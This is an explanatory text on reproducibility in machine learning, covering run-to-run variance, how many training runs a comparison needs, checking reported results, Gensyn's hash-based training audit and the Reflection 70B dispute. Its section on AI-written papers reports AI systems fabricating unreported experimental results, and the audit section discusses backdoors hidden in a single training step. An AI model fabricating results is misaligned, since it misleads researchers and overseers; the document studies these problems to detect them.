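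In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of random seeds from that of nondeterministic software by also training with new seeds and deterministic software. For a ResNet-50 network on the ImageNet image collection, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.05 points with fixed seeds and 0.10 points with new ones. Yet two fixed-seed networks disagreed on 14.7% of the test images, almost as many as the 14.9% for new seeds with deterministic software. Overall accuracy hardly changed because gains on some images cancelled losses on others.

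Differences between runs cancel less well in small groups. On a collection of celebrity photographs, the standard deviation of accuracy for older people was up to 3.3 times the figure for the whole collection. A conclusion about a subgroup therefore needs a measurement of how much that subgroup's results vary between runs. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that controlling nondeterminism is worthwhile only if researchers control every source of it. That makes sense if the aim is to make trained networks more alike, but fixing some random seeds can still help with debugging.

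In these experiments the data stayed the same. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, also varied which examples went into the training and test sets. They studied five tasks and did 200 runs for each source of variation in training, changing only that source. The choice of data caused the most variance. The initial weights usually caused less than half as much, and the data order and the hyperparameter search each caused about as much as the initial weights. Researchers who change only the initial weights therefore measure one of the smaller sources.

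The size of the test set explains much of the effect of the data. If a classifier has true accuracy $p$ and makes independent errors on $n$ test examples, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a 90% accurate classifier, the binomial formula gives a standard deviation in measured accuracy of 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 test images and 1.7 points with 300. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the formula agreed reasonably well with the variation they measured by resampling the data.

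Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen (2023), in *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*, repeated three small experiments on 13 types of processor and four software installations, keeping each experiment's data the same. They used deterministic settings and ran each experiment five times in each combination. Accuracy varied by more than 6 points in two experiments, while the third, a digit classifier, always scored above 99%. In one of the first two, the range exceeded 8 points because of a bug in NVIDIA's cuDNN library. NVIDIA had fixed the bug a year before the affected software package came out, but the package still contained the old version of the library.

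These ranges don't show that any machine is better than another. Repeats in a deterministic environment should all agree, so each environment in effect gave one result, and a new seed might have changed the order. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Coakley, 2024), a set of workshop slides, reports unpublished data in which the effects of changing the GPU and the libraries did not seem to accumulate. This would be expected if any small change is enough to alter the course of training.

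### Language models

Later studies have measured the same kinds of variation in language models. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) reported that researchers rarely measured this variation, even though they used benchmark scores to choose between training methods.

Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large body of text, seems fairly stable. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training mostly went the same way regardless of the seed, but a few runs were outliers.

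The stability of a result also depends on the benchmark. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether it helps to train a model on artificial symbol sequences before ordinary text. Across three seeds, the model trained only on ordinary text had average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the extra training added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so any one of the seeds would have been enough to find the gain. On a grammar test, however, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single seed could have shown either harm or benefit.

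Results can vary much more in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2 over five seeds on one language-understanding task, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the choice of questions gave an error of about ±3.4 points, and variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. Bouthillier and colleagues found the reverse in their tasks, so an experimenter can't assume that either source is larger.

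An experiment that includes both pretraining and fine-tuning has to repeat both. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026), which tests whether models of DNA can learn from less data, first fine-tunes a single pretrained model with three seeds. It then pretrains three models separately and fine-tunes each once, so that the spread includes both stages. If the two stages contribute independently, the variance of the average score over $m$ pretrained models, each fine-tuned $f$ times, is

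$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{fine}}^2}{mf}$$

Suppose pretraining and fine-tuning each independently add variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Fine-tuning one pretrained model ten times gives a mean score with a standard error of 0.52, while fine-tuning three pretrained models once each gives 0.41. With only one pretrained model, the standard error stays above 0.5 however many fine-tuning runs are added.

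Reasoning benchmarks may have so few questions that scores vary widely even without retraining, as in Yuan and colleagues' tests on 30 competition problems, described in the previous section.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points per run and that a new method is truly 0.5 points better than the old one. These numbers are invented, but they are similar to those for the ResNets above. If a researcher runs each method once, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of $0.6\sqrt{2} \approx 0.85$. The probability that the worse method scores higher is

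$$\Phi\left(-\frac{0.5}{0.85}\right) \approx 28\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $n$ runs of each method, the standard error of the difference in averages is $0.6\sqrt{2/n}$, so getting it down to 0.2 takes 18 runs each.

| Runs of each method | Standard error of the difference | Chance of ranking them wrongly | Chance of a significant difference at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
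| 1 | 0.85 | 28% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.49 | 15% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 9% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 3% | 46% |
| 18 | 0.20 | 0.6% | 71% |
| 31 | 0.15 | under 0.1% | 91% |

The chances in the last column apply when the researcher already knows the standard deviation. They are lower if she has to estimate it from the same few runs. With three to five runs of each method, she will usually rank the methods correctly but will seldom have strong evidence for the ranking.

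Bouthillier and colleagues suggest instead judging a new method by how often it would win if each method ran once. They recommend a threshold of 75%, and calculate that testing for it reliably takes 29 runs of each method. The method in the example would win 72% of the time, just short of the threshold. In simulations based on their five tasks, comparing single runs missed about 75% of the improvements that met the threshold, while their test missed about 30%.

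Pairing can reduce the number of runs. The researcher gives both methods the same data split and the same seeds in each pair of runs, then averages the differences. The variance of one difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, nine pairs give the same standard error as 18 unpaired runs of each method. In the language-model experiment above, the ordinary model's score varied by 0.5 points between seeds but the gain varied by 0.2, which suggests that pairing helped. Two networks with different structures use the same random numbers differently, so sharing a seed helps little, but sharing the data split may still help.

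More runs help less if they all share something arbitrary, such as one data split or one set of tuned hyperparameters. With an average correlation $\rho$ between the scores of $k$ runs, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ instead of zero. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the initial weights, 100 runs gave an estimate no more precise than about two fully independent runs would. When they varied everything except the hyperparameter search, 100 runs were as precise as between 2 and 100 independent ones, depending on the task. This approach took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours for repeating the search every time. For most comparisons, the improvement that requires the least computing is therefore to vary the data split, the data order and the other random choices along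 with the initial weights.

The calculations in the table also assume that scores follow a normal distribution. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, tested this with 100 seeds per experiment on one type of GPU. Only 2 of the 28 score distributions for image classifiers were far from normal, compared with 37 of the 94 for time-series forecasting models. The forecasting models also had nearly three times as many unusually bad runs. An average and a standard deviation can hide such runs, so a paper on forecasting should report every score, or at least the worst ones.

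### How a fixed seed preserves a lucky result

If a researcher tries several seeds and reports only the best score, she overstates the method's performance. With a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the best of three runs is on average 0.5 points above the method's true average, which is as large as the real gain in the example. The best of ten is on average 0.9 points above it. If she compares the best of ten runs of her method with one run of an equally good method, hers will score higher 10 times out of 11, because each of the 11 runs is equally likely to have the highest score.

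Publishing the seed doesn't correct for a lucky one. Suppose both methods average 90.0%, but seed 7 happens to give the new method 90.9%. Anyone who reruns the released code with seed 7 and deterministic settings on the same kind of machine will get exactly 90.9%. But as Gundersen and colleagues point out, getting the same outcome every time doesn't make a finding robust. To check for luck, a reader should choose ten new seeds before running anything and report all ten scores. If they average 90.0% with a standard deviation of 0.6, then 90.9% is about the score to expect from the best of ten seeds.

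Some researchers always use the same seed, often 0 or 42, which makes it harder to pick a favourable one. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* tested five seeds, including 42, and found no sign that any of them was better in general. But researchers can still get lucky when they choose hyperparameters. A researcher who tries 20 learning rates with seed 42 may choose one that did well only with that seed. Rerunning the code on a different GPU may remove this advantage, but it gives only one new score, which isn't enough to tell luck from a real gain.

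### When a model can be trained only once

Few researchers can afford to train a large language model 18 times, but many claims don't require it. A researcher can report that a particular model answers 70% of the questions on a test without training it again. She needs repeated runs only if she claims that her training method is better, and even then a large enough gain can make them unnecessary. If the scores of similar models have a standard deviation of 0.6 points across runs, a difference of 5 points between single runs is very unlikely to be chance.

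For smaller gains, a researcher can repeat the comparison on small models and use the spread of their results as a rough guide. Across image classification and forecasting, Coakley and Gundersen found no consistent relation between a model's size and how much its results vary. The gain may also change with size, which measuring the spread on small models would not reveal.

Another substitute is to repeat only the end of training. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the researchers ran the last 10% of training three times for a model with 1.6 billion parameters, using different text each time. The average score over ten tests had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, although scores on one test ranged from 73.8% to 75.1%. These figures probably understate the variation between complete runs, because all three models shared the first 90% of training. In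 *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, networks disagreed more when the researcher altered a weight earlier in training.

A single training run produces many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the spread in scores among the last few checkpoints when training again is too expensive. This requires only some extra evaluation, but the checkpoints all share the same initial weights and data order. In the experiment with artificial symbol sequences, the gain had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across checkpoints and varied by only 0.2 between seeds. The checkpoint spread therefore overestimated the variation between seeds, but one experiment doesn't show that it always will.

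A researcher can also ask the finished model each question several times. If $p_i$ is the chance that it answers question $i$ correctly, and it answers each of $n$ questions $K$ times, the variance of its score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{K}\right]$$

The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from the sampling of answers. For a test with 30 questions, an average 50% chance of a correct answer, and values of 0.10 for $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$ and 0.15 for $\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}$, the standard deviation is 9.1 points with one answer per question and 6.0 with 16. It is still 5.8 with 100 answers per question, because the test has only 30 questions. Comparing two models question by question on the same test removes much of the remaining variation.

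To estimate the uncertainty from the choice of questions, the researcher can resample the test set, a method called bootstrapping. She draws as many questions as the test contains, putting each one back after drawing it, and recomputes the score from the saved answers. The spread of scores over a thousand repetitions shows how much the score might change with other questions of the same kind. Because bootstrapping reuses the saved answers, it needs no new training, but it also doesn't measure variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the variation between training runs was larger than the variation from the choice of questions, so an error bar based only on the questions would have been far too short for a claim about the training method.

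### Replicable algorithms in learning theory

Learning theorists have asked whether an algorithm could give exactly the same answer on new data. Raff and colleagues trace this work to Russell Impagliazzo and colleagues (2022), who use "replicable" in yet another sense. Suppose two teams each collect a fresh sample of $n$ examples, $D_1$ and $D_2$, from the same population. They run the same algorithm $A$ with the same random numbers $r$. The algorithm is $\delta$-replicable if, for every population,

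$$\Pr\left[A(D_1; r) = A(D_2; r)\right] \geq 1-\delta$$

The two outputs have to be identical. Sharing a seed serves a different purpose here than in an identical rerun because the data are new.

For example, two teams measure the accuracy of the same classifier on different test samples and get 0.613 and 0.617. Each team rounds its estimate to the nearest point on a grid with a spacing of 0.02, using the shared random numbers to decide where the grid starts. If the grid has points at 0.591, 0.611 and 0.631, both teams report 0.611. If it has points at 0.605 and 0.625, the estimates fall on either side of the midpoint, 0.615, so one team reports 0.605 and the other 0.625. Over all possible starting points, the chance of disagreement is the distance between the estimates divided by the spacing, here $0.004/0.02 = 20\%$.

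The shift has to be random because a fixed grid fails for some populations. If the true accuracy lay exactly halfway between two grid points, the teams would disagree about half the time no matter how much data they collected. A random shift makes it unlikely that a midpoint falls between two close estimates, wherever the true value lies.

The cost is a much larger sample. If single measurements have standard deviation $s$, two independent averages of $n$ measurements differ by about $1.13\,s/\sqrt{n}$ on average. To keep the chance of disagreement at or below $\delta$ with grid spacing $\alpha$, each team needs roughly

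$$n \geq \left(\frac{1.13\,s}{\delta\,\alpha}\right)^2$$

For a classifier that is right about half the time, $s$ is 0.5. With a spacing of 0.02 and a 10% chance of disagreement, each team needs about 80,000 test examples. An ordinary estimate with a standard error of 0.01 needs only 2,500. Reducing the chance of disagreement to 1% raises the 80,000 to about 8 million.

According to Raff and colleagues, theorists have since found replicable algorithms for clustering, optimization and reinforcement learning, though for reinforcement learning the running time increases exponentially. They have also found close links between replicability and differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect an output. Ordinary neural-network training is far from meeting the definition of replicability, since slightly changing one weight produces a different network. Theorists also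 require a replicable algorithm to be accurate, because a program that ignores its data and always prints 0.5 is perfectly replicable.

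## Checking that a reported result was really produced

Someone who doubts that a published number was ever obtained can rerun the experiment identically. A match shows that the declared code, data and settings produce the number, but these materials could still be fraudulent. Drummond thought fraud too rare in machine learning to justify such checks.

### What a rerun exposes and what it misses

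An invented figure is the simplest case. If the authors published 94% and their program only reaches 91%, the rerun will show the gap.

A rerun can also catch authors who scored a different model from the one they describe. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, describe encountering this in image segmentation, where a program labels every pixel. Some teams raise a benchmark score by combining several models or by averaging predictions for several altered copies of each image. They barely mention this in their papers and leave it out of the released code, so nobody else can reach the score.

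A rerun can expose undisclosed training data only if it repeats the training. Suppose researchers secretly train on the test questions and then release the finished weights. Anyone who tests those weights will get the published score, but an investigator who trains a new model from the declared data will see the score fall. Hatta argues more generally that weights, code or data alone don't let an outsider check that the disclosed training produced the released model.

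| What the authors did | Testing the released weights again | Training again as declared |
|---|---|---|
| Invented the score | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Scored a different model from the one they released | Exposes it | Exposes it if the models' scores differ enough |
| Trained on undisclosed data | Misses it | Exposes it if the data changed the score enough |
| Tried many seeds and published the luckiest | Misses it | Misses it with the published seed; new seeds expose it |
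| Left out the experiments that went badly | Misses it | Misses it |
| Invented the data and shared them with the code | Misses it | Misses it |

If a team made up 2,000 patient records, rerunning its code on those records would still reproduce the reported result. An investigator would have to look for oddities in the records or ask the hospital named as their source whether it supplied them. A team that tried ten datasets and reported only the three on which its method won can share the real code for all three, so rerunning it won't reveal the other seven. Running that code on datasets the paper leaves out may reveal the selection.

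Hicsonmez and colleagues also warn of "lookup cheating", in which a program uses each test example's identifier to look up the stored answer. Such a program passes any rerun on the original files. Renaming the files or testing on new examples would expose it.

### Why a mismatch is not proof of fraud

If an experiment repeats bit for bit, any difference between the published number and the rerun needs an explanation. Most experiments don't, so the investigator has to allow for run-to-run variation, which can make a deliberately inflated score look honest. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, two honest runs will differ by up to 1.7 points in 95% of cases, and a score of 90.0% published as 91.0% would probably pass.

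More reruns can establish the method's true average precisely, but the authors could still plausibly attribute a reported score up to 1.2 points above that average to luck, because they reported only one run. If they had reported an average of five runs, luck could plausibly explain a gap of only about 0.5 points.

The research group Epoch AI tested one model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and compared its scores with the published ones. It found no significant difference for any model and concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. But the standard errors were 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a developer could have added about four points to its score without creating a significant difference. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers, and these averaged 1.1 points above Epoch's. That could easily be due to chance or a difference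 in prompts.

A large mismatch can also have innocent causes, such as a missing file, a newer library, the wrong checkpoint or a mistake by the investigator. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) mentions a challenge at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in which AI agents tried to reproduce papers. The organizers re-verified every refutation that an agent claimed.

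An investigator who has ruled out such causes should ask for the original run's logs, raw outputs and checkpoints. Authors who ran the experiment usually have some of these, though they may have deleted them. She can also check whether the published score is possible. On a test of 300 equally weighted questions, 274 correct answers give 91.33% and 275 give 91.67%, so no single run can score 91.37%. If the rest of the paper holds up, an impossible score is more likely to be a typing error than fraud.

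### Auditing a training run one step at a time

Donaghy and colleagues tried to train a whole language model in a way that could be checked without allowing for variation. They work for Gensyn, which sells verification technology and so gains if people come to expect this kind of proof. Their model, Open-1B (September 2026), has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Repeating the run on a single H100 would take more than three and a half years, but an outsider can repeat one step at a time and compare the result bit for bit.

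1. Every device does the arithmetic in the same order. Gensyn's library, RepOps, makes ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs round in the same way at each operation. Where the chips' abilities differ, RepOps holds all of them to the behaviour of the least capable.
2. The training data form one fixed sequence, whatever the number of GPUs. The seed decides which source supplies the next document, the order of the files within each source, and the order of the documents within each file. The program joins the documents and cuts the text into windows of 4,097 tokens.
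3. After each step, the program computes a hash, which is a checksum of the batch, the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's state. Gensyn publishes these hashes.
4. Every 100 steps, the program saves a complete checkpoint, which Gensyn also publishes.
5. An auditor loads a checkpoint and her computer does the work of the 48 GPUs one after another. It adds up their gradients in the order the cluster used, updates the weights and computes the hash. If this equals the published hash, the step happened as declared.

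The last step requires both machines to do the arithmetic in exactly the same way. To average gradients, an ordinary processor divides by the number of contributions, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by the reciprocal. The results can differ in the last digit unless the number of contributions is a power of two, so Open-1B uses the reciprocal everywhere. Because the auditor's machine differs from the cluster, her check is strictly an R4 reproduction of one step, but it is as exact as an identical rerun.

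She also needs the state from which the step began. To check step 12,345, she has to start from the checkpoint at step 12,300 and replay 45 steps. In the main stage of training, the median step took 28 seconds on the 48 GPUs, equivalent to roughly 20 minutes on one H100. This check would therefore take about 15 hours on one H100, and longer on a home computer.

All this made training much slower. On the full cluster of six machines, optimized PyTorch processed 5.2 times as many tokens per second as Open-1B's software without hashing. The actual run included hashing, which added about six seconds to every step and raised the ratio to 6.7. Open-1B also did much of its arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which takes less computing than the 16-bit format the PyTorch version used. When both used 16 bits, PyTorch was 8.8 times as fast. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) had reported an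 overhead of only about 60% for an earlier version of RepOps, but on an older GPU and against a different PyTorch set-up.

Partly because of this cost, Open-1B trained on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. Open-1B averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

A complete audit would prove that the declared data and recipe produced the published weights. It would not make an auditor "absolutely certain which biases may be present", as Donaghy and colleagues claim, because nobody can read 400 billion tokens and foresee what a model will learn from them. The audit also does not cover runs that the developers discarded. Donaghy and colleagues describe an earlier run whose gradients drifted upwards until the team changed the design, but the hashes of the final run would be the same if they had not disclosed it. RepOps is also proprietary,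 so auditors have to use the developer's own library to check the developer's work.

### How many steps auditors must replay

Call a step false if the declared data and code don't lead from its starting state to its published end state. If a fraction $f$ of the steps is false and an auditor replays $n$ steps chosen at random, the probability that she finds at least one false step is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

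For a long run, this gives the following chances.

| Share of false steps | 300 steps replayed | 1,000 steps replayed | Steps needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 10% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 1% | about 300,000 |

A trainer who skipped a tenth of the work to save money would soon be caught, but someone planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, is much harder to catch. Donaghy and colleagues cite research in which a few data points were enough to plant one, and these might fit into a single step. If only one step in 80,957 is false, which is close to the last row of the table, even 1,000 replays will almost certainly miss it.

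Open-1B needs many auditors. Its checkpoints divide the run into 810 stretches. If 810 people, each with one H100, took different stretches, they could replay the whole run in about two days. They would have to coordinate, because if each chose a stretch at random, any given stretch would have a 37% chance of going unchecked. With random choices, it would take about 2,430 people to reach a 95% chance of checking the stretch that contains a false step.

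A dishonest developer who expected auditors to replay only the first step after each checkpoint would falsify a later one, so auditors need to check other steps too, even though this takes much more work. They also have to choose the steps after the developer has published the hashes. An auditor working with the developer could vouch for a falsified stretch of training, so at least two auditors should check each stretch. If their findings differ, anyone can replay the disputed step to see who is right, because a correct replay has only one possible result.

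### Earlier schemes

The idea of logging a training run and replaying parts of it predates Open-1B. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that a trainer save checkpoints and record which examples went into each batch. A verifier then repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and accepts the record if the results are close enough. The method needs this tolerance because the verifier's hardware rounds differently. Jia and colleagues argued that faking a record would take at least as much computation as training the model. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), later researchers found ways to fake one with less computation.

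*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to test whether a given example was used in training. A model tends to fit examples it has just seen unusually well for a short time, and a verifier can look for this effect in the checkpoints. The method caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. The trainer can also commit to a seed before training, which makes it harder to pick a lucky one afterwards. This works only if the trainer can't make several commitments and reveal just one. Donaghy and colleagues object that both schemes give only probabilistic evidence and could miss a backdoor.

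Verde, a 2025 system from Gensyn, checks the work when a customer pays others to train a model. The customer gives the same job to two companies. If their final hashes differ, the companies compare hashes of earlier checkpoints to find where their runs first differed, then rerun that stretch with more frequent hashes until they narrow the disagreement to a single step. Within that step, they find the first operation on which they disagree. A referee recomputes only that operation, using about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The customer gets the right result if at least one company is honest, but pays for the work twice.

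Cryptographic proofs would remove the need for a second run, but Arun and colleagues estimate that they take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original program. *OVIG* (2026) still describes them as too computationally demanding for routine training of large models. It instead replays training and compares gradients, allowing differences up to a limit set from measurements of harmless variation.

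### The dispute over Reflection 70B

In early September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". It was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that, he said, had been trained to check its own answers. He published the weights and a list of high benchmark scores. VentureBeat (2024) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the published weights within days. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, this published version scored no better than the older Llama 3 and significantly worse than Llama 3.1.

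Shumer replied that something had gone wrong while uploading the weights, and gave some testers access to a version on a private server. Artificial Analysis found that this version performed much better, though still below the announced level, and said it could not verify which model it was testing. According to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024), new weights then appeared and again did significantly worse than the private version. Some users reported signs that the server was passing questions to Anthropic's Claude, and one publicly accused Shumer of fraud.

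Shumer apologized on 10 September for getting ahead of himself. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data and run the server, denied ever using another company's model but admitted that he could not yet reproduce the scores he had given Shumer. About a month after the launch, he published the weights, training data and scripts, along with an account in which he blamed a bug in the evaluation code. A later report by VentureBeat (2024) lists his old and new scores.

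| Benchmark | Announced | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| GPQA (science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% |

Chaudhary said he had reproduced all but two of the scores. Yuchen Jin, whose company had hosted the model, replied that at least four had changed. Either statement can fit the table, depending on how large a difference still counts as the same score. Nobody had agreed on that beforehand. Shumer conceded that the model had not reached the benchmarks he first reported.

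The outside tests showed that the published weights did not produce the published scores, but not why, and the accusation of fraud remained unproven. One sceptic pointed out that the developers could have used the intervening month to train a new model that fitted their account. Later reruns of the released files can't rule that out. If the developers had published a checksum of the weights with the scores on the first day, anyone could have checked whether the files released afterwards were the ones they had tested.

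### Papers written by AI systems

An AI system that writes a whole research paper can report experiments it never ran. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) gave six such systems short specifications based on eight prize-winning papers from ICML 2025. The systems produced 45 manuscripts. Eight were too short to review, and an automated reviewing process accepted 10 of the other 37. Three human experts then reviewed each of those 10, and in 59% of the reviews they reported fabricated or unsupported claims.

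The 59% is a share of reviews, not papers, and it combines fabricated results with claims that merely lacked support. The systems used language models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are far behind those of late 2026, so the figure is a poor guide to what newer systems would do.

The differences between the systems show how little a reader can tell from the text. The reviewers flagged claims in 67% of their reviews for Tiny Scientist and 59% for Agent Laboratory, both of which run experiments. The lowest rate, 33%, was for CycleResearcher, which writes papers without running experiments, so any new measurement in them must be made up. Its papers may have contained fewer measurements, but it is at least as likely that the made-up ones were harder to spot. Gaddipati and colleagues didn't check the experiments behind any of the manuscripts.

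A stricter method is to trace each reported number back to the run that produced it. Salunkhe and colleagues do this when they grade AI agents that try to reproduce papers. A second AI model reads the logs and saved outputs and treats the agent's report as unverified. If the agent copied a number from the original paper or wrote it into the program as a constant, its score is zero. Human authors could likewise link each number in a paper to a log and an output file.

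### When authors cannot release everything

Many authors can't or won't share enough for others to rerun their experiments. Hicsonmez and colleagues examined papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 40% to 50% came with code, depending on the conference, and the share fell at all five in 2025. Companies may have legal or commercial reasons to withhold code, and some data are private. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that conferences at least ask for two things that most authors can supply when they submit a paper.

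The first is the log of each main experiment, including the learning curves. Common software already records these. Reviewers would check whether the logs agree with the paper and could ask about gaps. The second is a file of the model's predictions and the program that computes the score from them. A reviewer would read the program, run it and compare the score with the published one. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, this took about 5 minutes for a short program and 45 minutes to an hour for a longer one.

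The conference would then publish a rating next to each paper. Logs could be rated consistent, inconclusive, inconsistent or unavailable, and scores would have a similar scale. Authors who can't provide the material would have to explain why. Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest starting with the logs and adding the second check once reviewers are used to the first.

These checks would probably catch more mistakes than fraud. Rescoring saved answers before the launch of Reflection 70B might have revealed a bug like the one Chaudhary described. But on a public benchmark, a forger can take the correct answers, make 6% of them wrong and submit a file that scores 94%. Learning curves are also easy to invent. Hicsonmez and colleagues admit that authors can forge the prediction files and that logs don't fully prevent data leakage. They argue that the checks would still make fraud somewhat harder, and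 less excusable once discovered, because the forger would have had to fabricate the supporting evidence as well as the score.

A hidden test set protects better against forged predictions, since the authors don't know the answers and the organizers compute the score. But it doesn't show which model made the predictions, and Hicsonmez and colleagues saw teams use undisclosed tricks on such benchmarks.

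Hicsonmez and colleagues also consider a secure server to which authors would upload private code, data and models. The server would run the experiment, and an AI auditor would search the code for stored answers and other shortcuts. Reviewers would get the outcome of the rerun without seeing the private material. Hicsonmez and colleagues think this is unlikely in the near future because the server would be expensive to run and difficult to secure.

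## Reproducing an experiment from its documentation

To find out whether a conclusion holds beyond the original run, a second team has to redo the experiment from whatever its authors shared. The less they shared, the more the team has to build and guess.

### What a success covers

Gundersen's types, R1 to R4, classify reproductions by what the second team works from. A successful reproduction suggests that the conclusion does not depend on the parts the team supplied itself. The table applies these types to the digit classifiers from the first section.

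| Type | Team works from | Example | A success suggests that the conclusion does not depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | Text, code and data | Run the authors' scripts on another computer | The original environment |
| R3 | Text and data | Write new classifiers and train them on MNIST | The original environment or code |
| R2 | Text and code | Run the authors' scripts on newly collected digits | The original environment or data |
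| R1 | Text only | Write new classifiers and collect new digits | The original environment, code or data |

R2 and R3 test different things, so neither is stronger in general. After an R3 success, it is still possible that the network performs better only on MNIST, while an R2 success could be due to a bug that favours the network. Each success also applies only to the alternative the team tried, such as one other GPU or one other implementation. A paper may need more than one label, because authors often release code for some of their experiments but not for others.

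### The procedure

The steps below draw partly on the method of *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2025), in which Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to reproduce 30 papers.

1. Choose the claim to test and the experiment that supports it. Gundersen and colleagues count each method run on each dataset as one experiment, and by that count one of their papers contained 68. Decide before running anything how closely the new result has to agree.
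2. List what the authors shared. If the paper has no link to code, search the web and GitHub for its title and look at the authors' own pages. Make sure the code is theirs and not a stranger's version. For data, check the version and the number of examples as well as the name.
3. Write down every gap in the documentation and the assumption that fills it.
4. Set a time limit. Without one, a team may stop as soon as the numbers match but keep looking for mistakes as long as they don't.
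5. Decide whether to ask the authors for help.
6. Build the missing parts, with the programming language and library versions that the paper names. Test each part on an input with a known answer.
7. Run the experiment with several seeds.
8. Keep every raw output, not just the averages, so that others can repeat the analysis.

The list of gaps for the digit experiment might look like this. The gaps are invented.

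| Gap in the paper | Assumption | Alternative to try |
|---|---|---|
| "We normalized the images", with no formula | Divide each pixel value by 255 | Also subtract the average |
| No number of training passes | Stop when the error on held-out images stops falling | Train for twice as long |
| No description of the held-out images | Use the last 5,000 training images | Draw 5,000 at random |
| No settings for the linear classifier | Tune it as carefully as the network | Use the library's defaults |

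Trying every combination of these choices would take 16 versions of the experiment, but changing one at a time takes only five. If the network wins in all five, the gaps probably don't matter. If one choice reverses the result, the conclusion depends on something the paper leaves out, and the team can't tell whether the original experiment was wrong.

Whether a team should ask the authors for help depends on what it wants to test. Gundersen and colleagues asked nobody, because they think the documentation should contain everything necessary. A team that mainly wants to know whether the conclusion is true has more reason to ask. But a private reply gives the team information that other readers lack, which breaks the condition of independence that Snelleman and colleagues set. Publishing the questions and answers would solve this by making the answers part of the documentation.

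### A trial with 30 highly cited papers

Gundersen and colleagues took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, as of January 2018. They set aside eight that required data or hardware they could not get, including the paper on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Of the other 22, seven had public code and data and 15 had only public data. The team spent at most 40 hours of focused work on each paper.

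| Shared material | Papers | Reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result | At least partly reproduced | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, code and data (R4) | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 86% | 49–97% |
| Text and data (R3) | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 33% | 15–58% |
| Both groups | 22 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 50% | 31–69% |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples. They account for chance in which papers succeeded, but not for how the team chose the papers.

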